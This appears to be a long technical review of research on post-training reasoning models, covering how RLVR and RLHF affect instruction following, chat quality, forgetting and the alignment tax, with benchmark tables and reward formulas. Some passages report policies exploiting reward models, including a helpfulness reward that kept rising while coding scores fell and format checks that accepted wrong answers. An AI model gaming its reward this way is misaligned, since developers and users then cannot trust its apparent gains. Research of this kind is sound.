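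The table shows scores from Guo and colleagues. IFEval uses programs to check whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a required format. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with another model's. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 (first SFT) | Dev2 (RLVR) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (final RL) |
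|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

R1-Zero started from a base model that had never learned to be an assistant, so its low chat scores don't show that RLVR damaged its conversation. The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is a better test of damage, because Dev1 already had a conversational manner before the team trained it by RLVR. Its AIME score then rose by 15 points, while IFEval barely changed, AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning training had limited influence on tests of user preference.

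Most of the improvement in instruction following coincided with SFT. IFEval rose by 36.7 points between R1-Zero and R1, with 31.2 gained in the two SFT stages and 5.2 in the final stage. A larger share of the gains in chat scores came in the final stage. AlpacaEval rose by 62.9 points, with 31.7 gained in the SFT stages and 25.5 in the final one. Arena-Hard rose by 16.7 points in the final stage, more than two-fifths of its total gain, while AIME rose by only 1.7.

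The last stage doesn't isolate the effect of preference rewards, although it looks like strong evidence for them. The team added general requests and reward models together, after 1,300 steps with verifiers alone, and reports no run with only one of them. Arena-Hard is also a doubtful measure of this stage, because the team gave DeepSeek-V3 Arena-Hard's judging instructions when collecting the preference pairs, so the reward model learned the benchmark's standards.

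The finished R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's late January 2025 ranking, which adjusts for length and formatting. The ranking is based on users' votes between two anonymous answers. Users never voted on Dev3, so the ranking can't show how much of R1's appeal came from the last stage.

Making R1 pleasant to use also lowered some of its reasoning scores. The first SFT stage cut AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 59.0%, which the team attributes to the small number of examples. Later stages reversed that drop, but R1 still finished below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero scored 88.1%. After all four stages, R1 also followed explicit instructions slightly less well than DeepSeek-V3, which had the same base model and scored 86.1 on IFEval. Almost all of R1's SFT examples contained a single exchange,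 and the team says this may have limited its ability to hold longer conversations.

### Instructions during a maths problem

R1's developers kept adding data to make it a general assistant. Researchers at several Chinese universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory studied what happens to instruction following when developers train only for reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces their benchmark, MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems with extra instructions. A model might have to solve the problem in fewer than 500 words, answer in Chinese, avoid commas or finish with an exact phrase. A third of the problems have one such constraint, a third have two and a third have three.

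Programs check every constraint, so the scores need no human or model judge. For a prompt with $n$ constraints, let $\mathbf{1}(C_i)$ equal 1 if the answer satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 otherwise. The benchmark gives each answer a hard and a soft score:

$$\text{HAcc}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(C_i),\qquad \text{SAcc}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(C_i).$$

An answer that meets two of three constraints gets 0 on the hard score and 0.67 on the soft score. MathIF scores the mathematics separately, so an answer can meet the constraints without being correct, and vice versa.

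Even the best of the 23 reasoning models in the study, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on only 50.7% of prompts. Size predicted performance poorly, as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Most models also solved fewer problems when constraints were added. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.3%.

These scores show that reasoning models often ignore instructions, but not that reasoning training is the cause. For that, Fu and colleagues trained four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family in several ways and compared each with its starting point. In some runs they used SFT on about 18,000 correct reasoning traces from a stronger model, and in others GRPO with a verifier, or both in turn. The results for the 7-billion-parameter general model were:

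| Training | All constraints met (%) | Average share of constraints met (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 33.13 | 13.59 |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 7.86 | 21.03 | 23.10 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 7.62 | 21.07 | 32.82 |
| RLVR alone | 10.48 | 27.26 | 28.39 |
| RLVR with an added format reward | 14.52 | 32.50 | 24.80 |

Without the format reward, every kind of training lowered the hard score of all four models, and all but one of these runs improved performance in mathematics. The consistency of the losses is more convincing than their size, since the models began with hard scores of only 9% to 16% and had little room to fall. One model's score fell from 10.00% to 9.52%, a difference of two prompts out of 420. The 7-billion-parameter model fell further, from 67 fully compliant answers to 44 after RLVR alone.

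SFT reduced its score even more, to 33. In three of the four models, imitating reasoning traces reduced the hard score more than RLVR did, so the problem can't be peculiar to reinforcement learning. Both methods trained the models on long solutions to maths problems that contained no instructions about style, which may matter more than whether the models learned by imitation or reinforcement.

The length of the reasoning seems to be part of the explanation. Fu and colleagues found that models complied less often when they wrote longer traces, though longer traces may also be a sign of harder problems. When they repeated the constraints at the end of the trace, just before the answer, Qwen3-32B's hard score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model was able to follow many of the instructions it had missed. However, its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

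In another experiment, the researchers continued RLVR on a small reasoning model with different limits on answer length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the hard score rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but maths accuracy dropped from 36.1% to 28.7%. With about 8,000 tokens, maths accuracy rose to 39.8% and the hard score fell to 14.3%. The trend isn't perfectly smooth across the two middle settings, but the extremes support the idea that there is a trade-off between long reasoning and instruction following in models trained this way.

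### When a learned format overrides a request

Fu and colleagues' starting models were poor at following instructions, which makes the harm hard to measure. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, started with an assistant that already followed instructions on how to report its final answer. Developers usually specify a format so that a verifier can find the answer and check it. Chang and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to put the answer inside a box and others to put it after four hash marks, both common formats for school maths problems. After 100 training steps, they tested every copy on both formats.

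Before training, the model used the hash format in 95.45% of its answers when asked to. The researchers repeated the training on boxed answers five times, changing only the random seed. Afterwards, the five copies used hashes on request about 60%, 26%, 98%, 60% and 21% of the time. When the four copies that got worse didn't use hashes, they almost always put the answer in a box. The same four copies got worse and the same one improved under two rewordings of the request.

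This probably happened because the requested format never varied during training. Every prompt asked for a box and every reward depended on one, so the policy could earn the same reward by learning "use a box" as by learning "use the format the user asks for". Only the second habit works when the user asks for a different format.

The damage was limited to copies trained on the boxed format. Copies trained on the hash format still used boxes at least 99.55% of the time when asked. One copy trained on boxes also avoided the damage, for reasons that aren't clear from the experiment, so a developer who ran the training once could have concluded that there was no problem. There was almost no interference in a test on another model, OLMo-2, with two data formats that it already handled more than 97% of the time.

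SFT can create the same habit. The researchers prepared 7,377 pairs of worked answers that were identical except for the marker before the final result, and changing that marker reversed which format the model favoured. This fits the MathIF results, where SFT did at least as much harm as RLVR in most models.

The study also shows that grading by format can exaggerate a gain in reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model seemed to improve by 64 percentage points when a program looked only for answers after hash marks, but by between 2 and 5 points when people read a sample of its responses and identified the answer in each. The sample was small and the estimate has wide statistical uncertainty, but even allowing for that, more than half of the apparent gain came from reporting answers in a form the program could read. RLVR had taught this model to follow that formatting instruction very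 reliably, while making another model less reliable at following a different instruction.

### Fewer ways to succeed

A model's average score can improve while its range of successful answers narrows. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on mathematics by RLVR, then sampled 32 answers from them to each of a set of instruction-following prompts. They measured the average score with pass@1, the average share of answers that succeed, and the range with best@32, the share of prompts on which at least one of the 32 answers succeeds.

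If a model succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

At $p=0.10$ this is about 97%, and at $p=0.01$ it is about 28%. Yet a fall in $p$ from 0.10 to 0.01 lowers average success on that prompt by only 9 points, which a gain elsewhere can easily hide.

The researchers found roughly that. After maths training, pass@1 rose by 1.6 to 7.9 points on IFEval and a newer test, IFBench, while best@32 fell by 3.7 to 11.4 points. On prompts where the model had sometimes succeeded, it moved towards always succeeding or always failing. A single response would therefore be slightly more likely, on average, to follow the user's instructions, but repeated attempts at the same prompt would more often all fail.

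The rise in average success seems to contradict the MathIF result, especially as both teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Fu and colleagues' RLVR run lowered the model's hard score on MathIF from 9.8% to 7.9%, while Wei and colleagues' run raised its pass@1 on IFEval by 7.9 points. The runs used different maths problems, but the benchmarks also test different skills. IFEval contains general requests, and a base model may get better at these just by learning to give orderly answers. In MathIF, the model has to follow an instruction while it solves a problem, which is where a long trace is most likely to interfere. "Reasoning training reduces instruction following" is therefore too broad a summary of either study.

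The narrowing matters to developers because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt on which every attempt fails. If a developer trains a model on mathematics before instruction following, the model may fail every attempt at some prompts it could once have managed, and so learn nothing from them.

Wei and colleagues also trained the models to follow instructions, using a verifier, and the models then solved fewer AIME maths problems at every number of attempts. They also began more of their replies with an answer and fewer with step-by-step work. When the researchers switched one of these models to maths training, the share of prompts that drew both correct and incorrect answers fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps, which left GRPO almost no differing results to compare.

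The change was concentrated at the beginning of the reply. On AIME problems, RLVR changed the model's probabilities for the first token 10 to 107 times as much as for tokens in the interior of the reply. Where the trained and base models differed most, the trained model's most likely token was usually already among the base model's top three. When Wei and colleagues changed how replies opened, the model's success rate on the problems changed too. This suggests that the model had mostly kept its mathematical ability but had become less likely to start in a way that used it. However, each type of training had only one run, and the variation between Chang and colleagues' seeds suggests that more are needed.

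### Is the reward too narrow?

A defender of RLVR could argue that these failures come from narrow rewards and that checking more things would fix them. Several of the experiments support this. DeepSeek's language reward stopped its model from mixing languages. In Fu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, a small bonus for marking off the reasoning restored most of the instruction following lost to RLVR, although it reduced the gain in mathematics and did not help the two maths-specialised models. When Chang and colleagues dropped the format requirement in one run of a smaller model and rewarded only the correct answer, the model no longer favoured the format it had trained on.

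Developers can also reward instruction following directly. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released a test, IFBench, with a training set, IFTrain, whose constraints a program can check. The test uses different constraints from the training set, so a model can't do well just by memorising the ones it trained on. Wei and colleagues used IFTrain for instruction training, and average success rose on both IFEval and IFBench.

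A simple program can't check some instructions, such as a request for a formal tone. *VerIF* (Peng et al., 2025) uses code to check the constraints that a program can verify and a large reasoning model to judge the rest. It reports that reinforcement learning with this combination improved two models on several instruction-following tests without harming their general abilities. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren et al., 2025) focuses on reasoning models and builds the reward from the model's own signals instead of relying on a stronger outside model. It reports that this method, called self-supervised reinforcement learning, improved instruction following while maintaining reasoning performance.

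This is good evidence that RLVR need not make models worse at following instructions. Developers seem able to avoid much of the loss by including instructions in training and rewarding the model for following them. This is weaker evidence that verifiers can replace preference-based training in conversation, because following stated constraints is only part of answering someone well.

Suppose a user writes, "My father found out yesterday that he has diabetes. Explain what this means in under 150 words, without jargon." A program can count the words, and a model can judge whether the language is plain. An answer could pass both checks and still frighten the user, dwell on the history of insulin or fail to mention that there are different types of diabetes. The user didn't ask for tact or a sensible choice of facts, so no stated constraint covers them. Someone could add these to a list of criteria,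 but would then be deciding what makes an answer good and how much each quality should count, and a judge would have to apply the list. The training would then be preference-based in the wide sense, whatever the developer calls the reward.

VerIF already relies on a model's judgement to check softer constraints. The model judges only whether an answer meets a condition the user set, and people would probably agree on that more often than on which of two answers is better. Rewards for meeting such conditions can also conflict with rewards based on preferences, as NVIDIA's developers found when training Nemotron-Cascade.

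A format check can miss errors even in mathematics. Chang and colleagues trained a model on school problems to put its answer after hash marks, then tested it on harder problems. In 67 of its 500 responses, the correct value appeared in a box but a wrong value followed the hash marks. In one, the model correctly calculated −50 but then gave 50 as its final answer. A checker that looked only for the required format would have accepted all 67. Wei and colleagues also found that gains in mathematics or in instruction following carried over only partly to answers that were correct and also followed the instructions, which is what a user needs when asking for a maths solution within a word limit.

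DeepSeek's developers did not rely on verifiers alone outside reasoning tasks. For general requests, they designed thinking traces that considered the user's situation and unstated needs, had people check the outputs, and taught the model this style through SFT. Guo and colleagues write that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that a policy can exploit a reward model more easily as training goes on. In one of their runs, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. They therefore limited reinforcement learning on tasks without dependable rewards to a few hundred steps.

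## Does human feedback help or harm reasoning?

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in a short final phase of R1's training, but NVIDIA used them much more. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes at least 800 steps of RLHF before any training on maths or code with a verifier. After RLHF, the models were better at chat, programming, science and, to a lesser extent, maths, even though the RLHF prompts contained no maths or competitive programming. They also became much worse at following explicit instructions.

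### RLHF before the verifiers

The NVIDIA team made three models by running SFT on two of Alibaba's base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, largely with answers written by DeepSeek's models. One 8B model, which the team calls unified, could either write a thinking trace or answer at once, depending on a flag in the user's message. The other two, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, always reasoned first. The team then ran five stages of reinforcement learning: RLHF, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. It published test scores for the models after each stage.

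The team trained the RLHF reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of human judgements. For the rest, the team had one DeepSeek model answer a prompt and a stronger one answer a slightly different prompt, then labelled the stronger model's response as worse because it addressed the wrong prompt. The reward therefore came only partly from human feedback in the strict sense.

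The team built this classic single-score reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It scored only the text after the thinking trace, unless the policy was still thinking when it reached the limit of about 12,000 tokens. In that case, it scored the whole unfinished response and usually gave it a low score. A program also heavily penalised replies that contained other languages when the prompt was in English. Training used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no drift penalty, and ran for 800 steps on the 8B models and 900 on the 14B model. The team left mathematics and competitive programming to later stages, where verifiers could score them more reliably.

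Each cell in the table gives a model's score after SFT, after RLHF and after the final stage.

| Test | 8B unified | 8B thinking only | 14B thinking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 70.0 → 90.1 → 87.9 | 71.7 → 89.9 → 85.8 | 76.9 → 93.1 → 89.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 → 67.2 → 71.1 | 56.7 → 67.3 → 71.4 | 63.1 → 72.3 → 74.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 → 75.0 → 80.1 | 71.6 → 75.1 → 81.4 | 81.1 → 81.8 → 83.3 |
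| GPQA Diamond | 63.5 → 66.8 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 67.3 → 66.7 | 68.3 → 71.3 → 69.6 |
| IFEval | 70.8 → 50.1 → 90.2 | 66.3 → 45.5 → 83.7 | 69.8 → 56.2 → 81.9 |

RLHF raised Arena-Hard by 16 to 20 points, LiveCodeBench by 9 to 11, GPQA Diamond by about 3 and AIME 2025 by 0.7 to 3.5. It lowered IFEval by 14 to 21 points. (The paper prints a rise of 19.2 on Arena-Hard for the 14B model, but the scores it gives are 16.2 apart.)

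Most surprisingly, RLHF accounted for almost three-quarters of the total gain on LiveCodeBench in the 8B models and four-fifths in the 14B model, while the stage devoted to competitive programming added only 2 to 4 points. LiveCodeBench v6 has 454 problems and the team averaged scores over eight attempts at each, so a ten-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that RLHF helps with mathematics is weaker. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain from RLHF was about one problem. The 8B models gained two to three times as much from the later mathematics stage as from RLHF.

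These shares probably overstate RLHF's contribution, because the first stage has the easiest mistakes to fix. In an early study, the team ran the mathematics and programming stages before RLHF, but it changed the order because models that had been through RLHF began mathematics training at a higher level and needed fewer steps. However, the paper gives no final scores for the earlier order or for a pipeline without RLHF. The results are therefore good evidence that RLHF improved these models' reasoning at that point in training, but not that the finished models needed it.

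### Why would chat training improve code?

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to less repetition and shorter reasoning. The SFT models had learned from long reasoning traces and tended to write long, repetitive reasoning themselves, and some reached the tests' 64,000-token limit before answering. RLHF made their reasoning more compact, so they could finish more answers. On LiveCodeBench, RLHF sharply shortened the unified model's reasoning and raised its accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems.

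Finishing more answers could produce a large gain with no improvement in reasoning. Suppose that 15% of the SFT model's coding attempts had run out of space and counted as wrong. To score 56.7% overall, the model must have solved

$$\frac{56.7\%}{0.85}\approx 66.7\%$$

of the attempts it finished. If it then finished every attempt with the same accuracy, its score would rise by ten points, which is almost exactly what RLHF achieved. This probably overstates the effect, since models are more likely to run out of space on hard problems. The paper doesn't report how many LiveCodeBench attempts were unfinished, but it says that small and medium-sized SFT models typically left 15% to 20% of AIME attempts incomplete under a limit of 32,000 tokens, half the limit in the final tests.

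Any reward that penalised length might therefore have had the same effect. This is plausible because the reward model scored finished responses without their thinking traces, so its preferences could shorten the traces only indirectly, whereas the 12,000-token limit directly pushed the policy to finish thinking in time. The later mathematics stage shows that a verifier can also make reasoning more compact. Under a 24,000-token limit, models typically began with 30% to 50% of their attempts unfinished, and this fell to around 15% within about 100 steps.

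However, several of the team's experiments suggest length isn't the whole explanation. The next stage, instruction following, cut the unified model's reasoning on coding problems by another 20%, but accuracy fell by 0.5%. Shortening alone had stopped helping by then, although RLHF may already have removed most of the useless text.

In another experiment, the team ran the same RLHF recipe on an older 7B reasoning model, changing only the size of the reward model. The smallest reward model (7B) pushed the policy towards longer outputs, while the largest (72B) kept the length much more stable. AIME 2025 accuracy was also about 3% higher with the largest, so the quality of the judgements seems to have mattered for mathematics. It mattered much less for code, where results differed by no more than 1%. This fits the idea that the coding gain came mostly from something other than fine judgements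 of quality. However, the policy had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, so it may have had less waste to remove.

For the unified model, the team compared RLHF in thinking mode only, in answer-at-once mode only, and with half the prompts in each. The half-and-half version gave the best overall results in chat, mathematics and coding, although the model wrote a thinking trace in all three tests. This suggests that RLHF does more than penalise long traces. If that were its only benefit, training in thinking mode on every prompt should have worked at least as well.

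The paper doesn't report the direct control needed to show how much of the gain came from length alone. That would be a run with the same prompts, token limit and language penalty, but a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 for not finishing. The paper does warn that in mathematics, giving zero reward to every overlong attempt can penalise necessary reasoning on hard problems and sharply reduce performance. A length penalty might have produced much of NVIDIA's coding gain if it avoided that problem, but it wouldn't by itself have taught the model to write answers that people like.

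The team's later work suggests that preferences alone don't reliably keep answers short. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjusted the RLHF reward for length and added a bonus for concise, good-quality answers when training NVIDIA's next model.

### How good does the reward model have to be?

NVIDIA's ablations also show that the case for RLHF depends on the reward model. With the 7B reward model, training collapsed early unless the team added safeguards. A drift penalty alone allowed 350 usable steps. Averaging the loss within each answer and limiting extreme rewards extended this to 950. With the 72B reward model, the team removed these safeguards and got similar or slightly better results. Training did not need the drift penalty here, which Lambert calls the main defence against over-optimisation, although the later model's RLHF stage used one again to protect the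 model's other abilities.

The smaller reward model also rewarded style over content. A policy trained with the 7B reward model lost more points when Arena-Hard scores were adjusted for style, including length. The unified 8B model, trained with the 72B reward model, scored 91.0 without the adjustment and 89.4 with it, so length and formatting explain little of its high score. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, so these scores aren't direct evidence that people preferred the answers.

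Reasoning models were poor starting points for this kind of reward model. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better answer higher, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 93.2. One built on Qwen3-14B, which can reason before answering, scored 91.7 with thinking switched off and only 46.4 with it on. The team suspects that Qwen3's training had focused on mathematics and code rather than general human preferences. This explanation is untested, and the gap with thinking switched off is small. But if it's correct, reasoning training could make a model less useful for providing the feedback used to train the next one.

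### When an instruction and a preference conflict

The drop in IFEval scores is the clearest harm from RLHF in these experiments. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the similarity between some of the RLHF prompts and those in IFEval, and to a reward model that favoured qualities that can conflict with strict constraints. If a user asks for an answer entirely in lowercase, for example, a reward model trained on general preferences may still score one with normal capitalisation higher. Scores on the newer IFBench rose slightly after RLHF, which fits the explanation about overlapping prompts, though the models started at only 21% to 24%, so their scores had less room to fall.

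After RLHF had weakened the models' compliance with instructions, the next stage rewarded them for meeting constraints that a program could check. In early experiments, a reward based only on these checks made the models' answers worse on Arena-Hard. A badly written summary could earn full reward if it stayed under the word limit.

For the two thinking-only models, the team combined the two signals. If $s_i$ is the reward model's raw score for answer $i$, the policy receives

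$$r_i=\begin{cases}1+\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-\hat{s}_i}} & \text{if the answer passes the check,}\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \hat{s}_i=\frac{s_i-\mu_s}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores in the group. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so an answer that passes always earns more than 1 and an answer that fails always earns nothing.

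Suppose four answers to one prompt have raw scores of 3, 1, −1 and 1, and the fourth breaks the constraint. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is √2, so the normalised scores are about 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. The rewards are then about 1.80, 1.50, 1.20 and 0. GRPO normalises these rewards again to calculate the advantages. The last two columns show the advantages the team would have got from each signal alone.

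| Answer | Raw score | Passes check | Combined reward | Advantage | Advantage, check only | Advantage, reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Yes | 1.80 | +0.99 | +0.58 | +1.41 |
| B | 1 | Yes | 1.50 | +0.55 | +0.58 | 0 |
| C | −1 | Yes | 1.20 | +0.10 | +0.58 | −1.41 |
| D | 1 | No | 0 | −1.64 | −1.73 | 0 |

Training on the check alone reinforces A, B and C equally, although the reward model scores C much lower. Training on the reward model alone discourages C, which followed the instruction, and leaves D unchanged. The combined reward strongly discourages D and still favours A over C. Unlike a simple sum, it prevents a large raw score from outweighing a failed check. If every answer passes, the policy can still learn which is best, whereas the check alone would give it no signal.

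The team instead limited the unified model's instruction training to answer-at-once mode. The improvement carried over to thinking mode, where the final model scored 85.3 on IFEval.

Both methods reduced the conflict but did not remove it. The instruction stage raised IFEval by 25 to 40 points, to well above its level before RLHF, but lowered Arena-Hard by 2 to 4 points. This drop accounts for most of the later fall in Arena-Hard, from 90.1 to 87.9 for the unified model and from 93.1 to 89.5 for the 14B model. The benefit of combining the signals is hard to measure because the paper gives no scores for the simpler reward that the combined one replaced.

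Wang and colleagues expected that a stronger reward model, perhaps one that writes out an assessment, could reduce the damage to instruction following. Results from the next Nemotron model offer some support for this. Its generative reward model compared two answers in writing before scoring them, and Yang and colleagues report that RLHF then had a negligible effect on instruction following. But they also trained for only about 30 steps, used a drift penalty and ran RLHF only in thinking mode, so the reward model may not be the reason. When they tried RLHF in both modes, which had worked best for the first model, instruction following fell so far that they couldn't fully recover the earlier gains.

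### Does later training erase earlier training?

Training in separate stages works only if each stage mostly preserves earlier gains. Neural networks often lose old abilities as they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is less prone to this than SFT. SFT trains a model on a fixed set of examples, so the model can lose old behaviour that those examples don't include. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so it keeps producing old behaviour that remains useful. It can also earn the reward in its own way instead of having to match a particular text.

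Studies comparing reinforcement learning with SFT support the general claim. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning forgot substantially less than those trained with SFT across several tasks and model families, mainly because they trained on their own outputs and not because of the drift penalty. This helps explain why NVIDIA could do without one.

*RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting depended on how far the trained model's probabilities on the new task had moved from the original model's. It then compared four methods on science questions, training on either the model's own fresh answers or fixed data, each with and without negative examples. The methods that used fresh answers reached the same performance while moving the probabilities much less, whether or not they used negative examples. The fixed-data method with negative examples was SimPO,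 a relative of DPO, so preference training on stored pairs may cause more forgetting than RLHF on fresh answers.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal components of a 3B Qwen model as it learned scientific question answering, and found that the change in the model's output probabilities did not fully predict what it forgot. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind the model's earlier abilities than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

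These studies compare reinforcement learning with SFT. Nemotron-Cascade offers more direct evidence because it applied different kinds of reinforcement learning in sequence and measured scores after each stage. The mathematics stage lowered Arena-Hard by 0.9 to 2.3 points, the programming stage raised it by 0.5 to 1.4, and the software repair stage changed it by less than half a point. Wang and colleagues attribute most of these changes to ordinary variation between tests and saved versions of the model. Training with verifiers on mathematics and code therefore preserved most of the chat ability the models had gained from RLHF.

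RLHF itself did more harm, erasing up to 21 points of the instruction-following gains from SFT. This fits the argument of Wang and colleagues, who expect forgetting when a new reward sharply conflicts with an old one, especially on similar prompts. Both conditions applied to RLHF and IFEval. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers can still make it lose a behaviour if the reward favours something else.

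Yang and colleagues became more cautious after adding further kinds of training. They write that a well-designed sequence of stages "does not fully eliminate capability drift" and that the best order depends on the model. They noticed that some training with verifiers shortened reasoning and could hurt mathematics, and that RLHF could hurt instruction following. To recover lost abilities, they added a stage in which the model learned from its strongest earlier versions.

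### The alignment tax

Before reasoning models, developers mostly worried that RLHF would make models less capable, a loss they called the alignment tax. InstructGPT's developers mixed ordinary text into reinforcement learning to limit this loss.

Recent experiments show that the alignment tax still exists. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied RLHF to Qwen3-8B, a finished model already strong at mathematics and coding, in separate runs with six generative reward models. Two were ordinary Qwen3 models acting as judges, two were trained to match the verdicts in the preference data, and two were trained to reach the right verdict for the right reasons, with another model checking each explanation against a reference.

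| Reward model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.6 | 50.8 | 32.0 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 64.8 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 46.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 58.3 | 47.4 | 30.3 | 53.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 64.2 | 51.5 | 26.9 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 64.1 | 50.5 | 29.6 | 51.0 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 64.8 | 50.1 | 31.6 | 55.9 |
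| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 67.2 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 60.2 |

All six runs greatly improved Arena-Hard scores but lowered AIME 2025 scores. The AIME losses ranged from 0.4 to 9.3 points, the largest equal to about three problems. All six runs were compared with the same starting score, so if that score was slightly high by chance, every loss would look too large. But GPQA Diamond scores also fell in all six runs and LiveCodeBench scores in five, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

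The size of the loss depended heavily on the reward model. The two trained 8B reward models agreed with human preferences on HelpSteer3 almost equally often, 72.9% and 73.1% of the time, but the policy trained with the one that had also learned to give sound reasons scored almost six points higher on AIME 2025. A reward model can correctly prefer a sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points, and the policy may then learn to produce more bullet points. Across the reward models, agreement with the reference verdicts on HelpSteer3 predicted the trained policy's average performance only weakly, with a correlation of 0.37. A measure that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.95, though the number of reward models was small.

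Alignment training can reduce reasoning performance much more in one model than in another. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an adapter that learns from an alignment reward and has an adjustable strength. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics from 82.2 to 65.5, but cut Llama 3.1 8B's only from 57.0 to 54.7. Both models improved on a test of truthfulness.

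Safety training can also weaken reasoning when it doesn't use preference comparisons. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained reasoning models on examples of safe behaviour and found that average reasoning accuracy fell by 7.1% with one dataset and 30.9% with another. These losses came from alignment training in a broad sense, so they provide little evidence of how much RLHF harms reasoning.

A likely reason the NVIDIA result differs from that of *R-Align* is that NVIDIA's models came straight from SFT and still had many repetitive or unfinished answers to fix, while Qwen3-8B had already been through its developer's full post-training. The two teams also used different kinds of reward model. The models' starting strength does not explain the difference. Before RLHF, NVIDIA's two 8B models had scored 71.6 and 72.8 on AIME 2025, higher than Qwen3-8B's 67.6, though the teams may have tested them differently.

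The choice of prompts probably contributed too. In an early NVIDIA experiment, including math prompts in RLHF lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. After the team removed those prompts, the unified model gained about that much from RLHF.

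## Does learning to reason improve everyday answers?

No program can check whether a meal plan, an awkward email or an essay outline is good, so RLVR can't directly teach a model to reason about them. But people think before they write such things, and models might benefit from doing so too. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by having models write a thinking trace before answering, then scoring only the answers with a reward model. Thinking raised the models' chat scores, but the preference reward raised them much more. When people compare larger models' answers with and without thinking, they don't consistently prefer the ones with thinking.

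### A thinking trace with a preference reward

The researchers call their method reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). Apart from a very small drift penalty, training maximises

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\big].$$

The trace $z$ comes from RLVR and the learned score $r_\phi(x,y)$ from RLHF. As in RLVR, the reward depends only on the answer, so training favours planning habits, such as listing the user's requirements, that lead to higher-scoring answers. When the reward model scored the trace and answer together, one model's average over seven tests fell from 42.1 to 36.4.

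Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in 40 runs, using DPO, PPO and GRPO. Some runs started from the base models and others from the developers' own assistants, the "Instruct" versions. Most runs began with SFT on about 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had no access to Gemini's own reasoning traces, so they asked it to write a plan before each answer. Reinforcement learning then used about 7,500 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot.

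The team paired each thinking run with a non-thinking run that used the same requests, reward model, algorithm and Gemini answers, but with the plans removed from the answers. Any difference within a pair should come from thinking or from chance variation between runs.

### How much did thinking add?

The main results are averages of three chat tests in which a model judges the answers: AlpacaEval 2.0, WildBench, and a newer version of Arena-Hard. WildBench has 1,024 requests from real users, each with its own rubric. Each cell in the table gives the GRPO score without thinking, then with it.

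| Starting model | Chat average | Creative writing | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after SFT | 35.8 → 44.0 | 83.6 → 84.3 | 21.1 → 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after SFT | 31.8 → 39.2 | 72.6 → 75.6 | 17.0 → 20.1 |
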